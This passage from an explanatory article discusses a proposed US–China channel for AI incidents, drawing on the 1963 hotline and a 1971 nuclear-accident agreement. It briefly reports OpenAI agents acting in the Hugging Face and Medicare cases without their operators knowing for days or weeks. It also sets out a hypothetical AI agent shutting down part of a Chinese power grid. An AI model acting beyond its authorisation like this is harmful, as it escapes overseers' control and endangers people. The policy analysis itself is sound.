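Bessent said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, though nobody has defined "major". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts.

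#### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it was working by 30 August, about ten weeks later. They chose teleprinters over telephones so that leaders would have time to think and translators would make fewer mistakes. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight weeks after announcing the AI channel, so it was not yet late by the standard of the 1963 link.

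The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during their war with Egypt and its allies. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. He could explain the flight because he knew whose aircraft they were and what orders they had.

#### When nobody knows who gave the order

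If an AI agent running on American computers shut down part of a Chinese power grid, the American president might not know whether a company's test had gone wrong, a criminal was responsible or an American agency had ordered the attack without telling the White House. OpenAI took days or weeks to learn what its own agents had done in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. Lee and Hedlin warn in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese AI companies don't currently give their governments the information that a security channel between the two countries would need. In China, several agencies share responsibility for overseeing AI companies.

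A channel would still let Washington tell China that it was investigating, ask for technical records from the grid and give warning before the agent reached other targets. The two sides could agree to delay retaliation for a day. If Washington had to cut off a data centre that Chinese firms also used, it could explain why.

A message can't prove that nobody gave the order, because a guilty government would deny it too. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. A denial that they would expect from any government leaves the figure at 30 per cent. Now suppose the Americans quickly provide a way to stop the agent, which an innocent government would do 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent. The chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

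(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.

The Americans can offer this help only if they have prepared a way to identify and stop the agent. They may also hesitate to hand over its logs, which could reveal what their models can do.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a rule for the first hours of an incident. Each side had to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. Covering unexplained incidents is useful because it requires a warning before anyone knows the cause. The other side also has to be willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.
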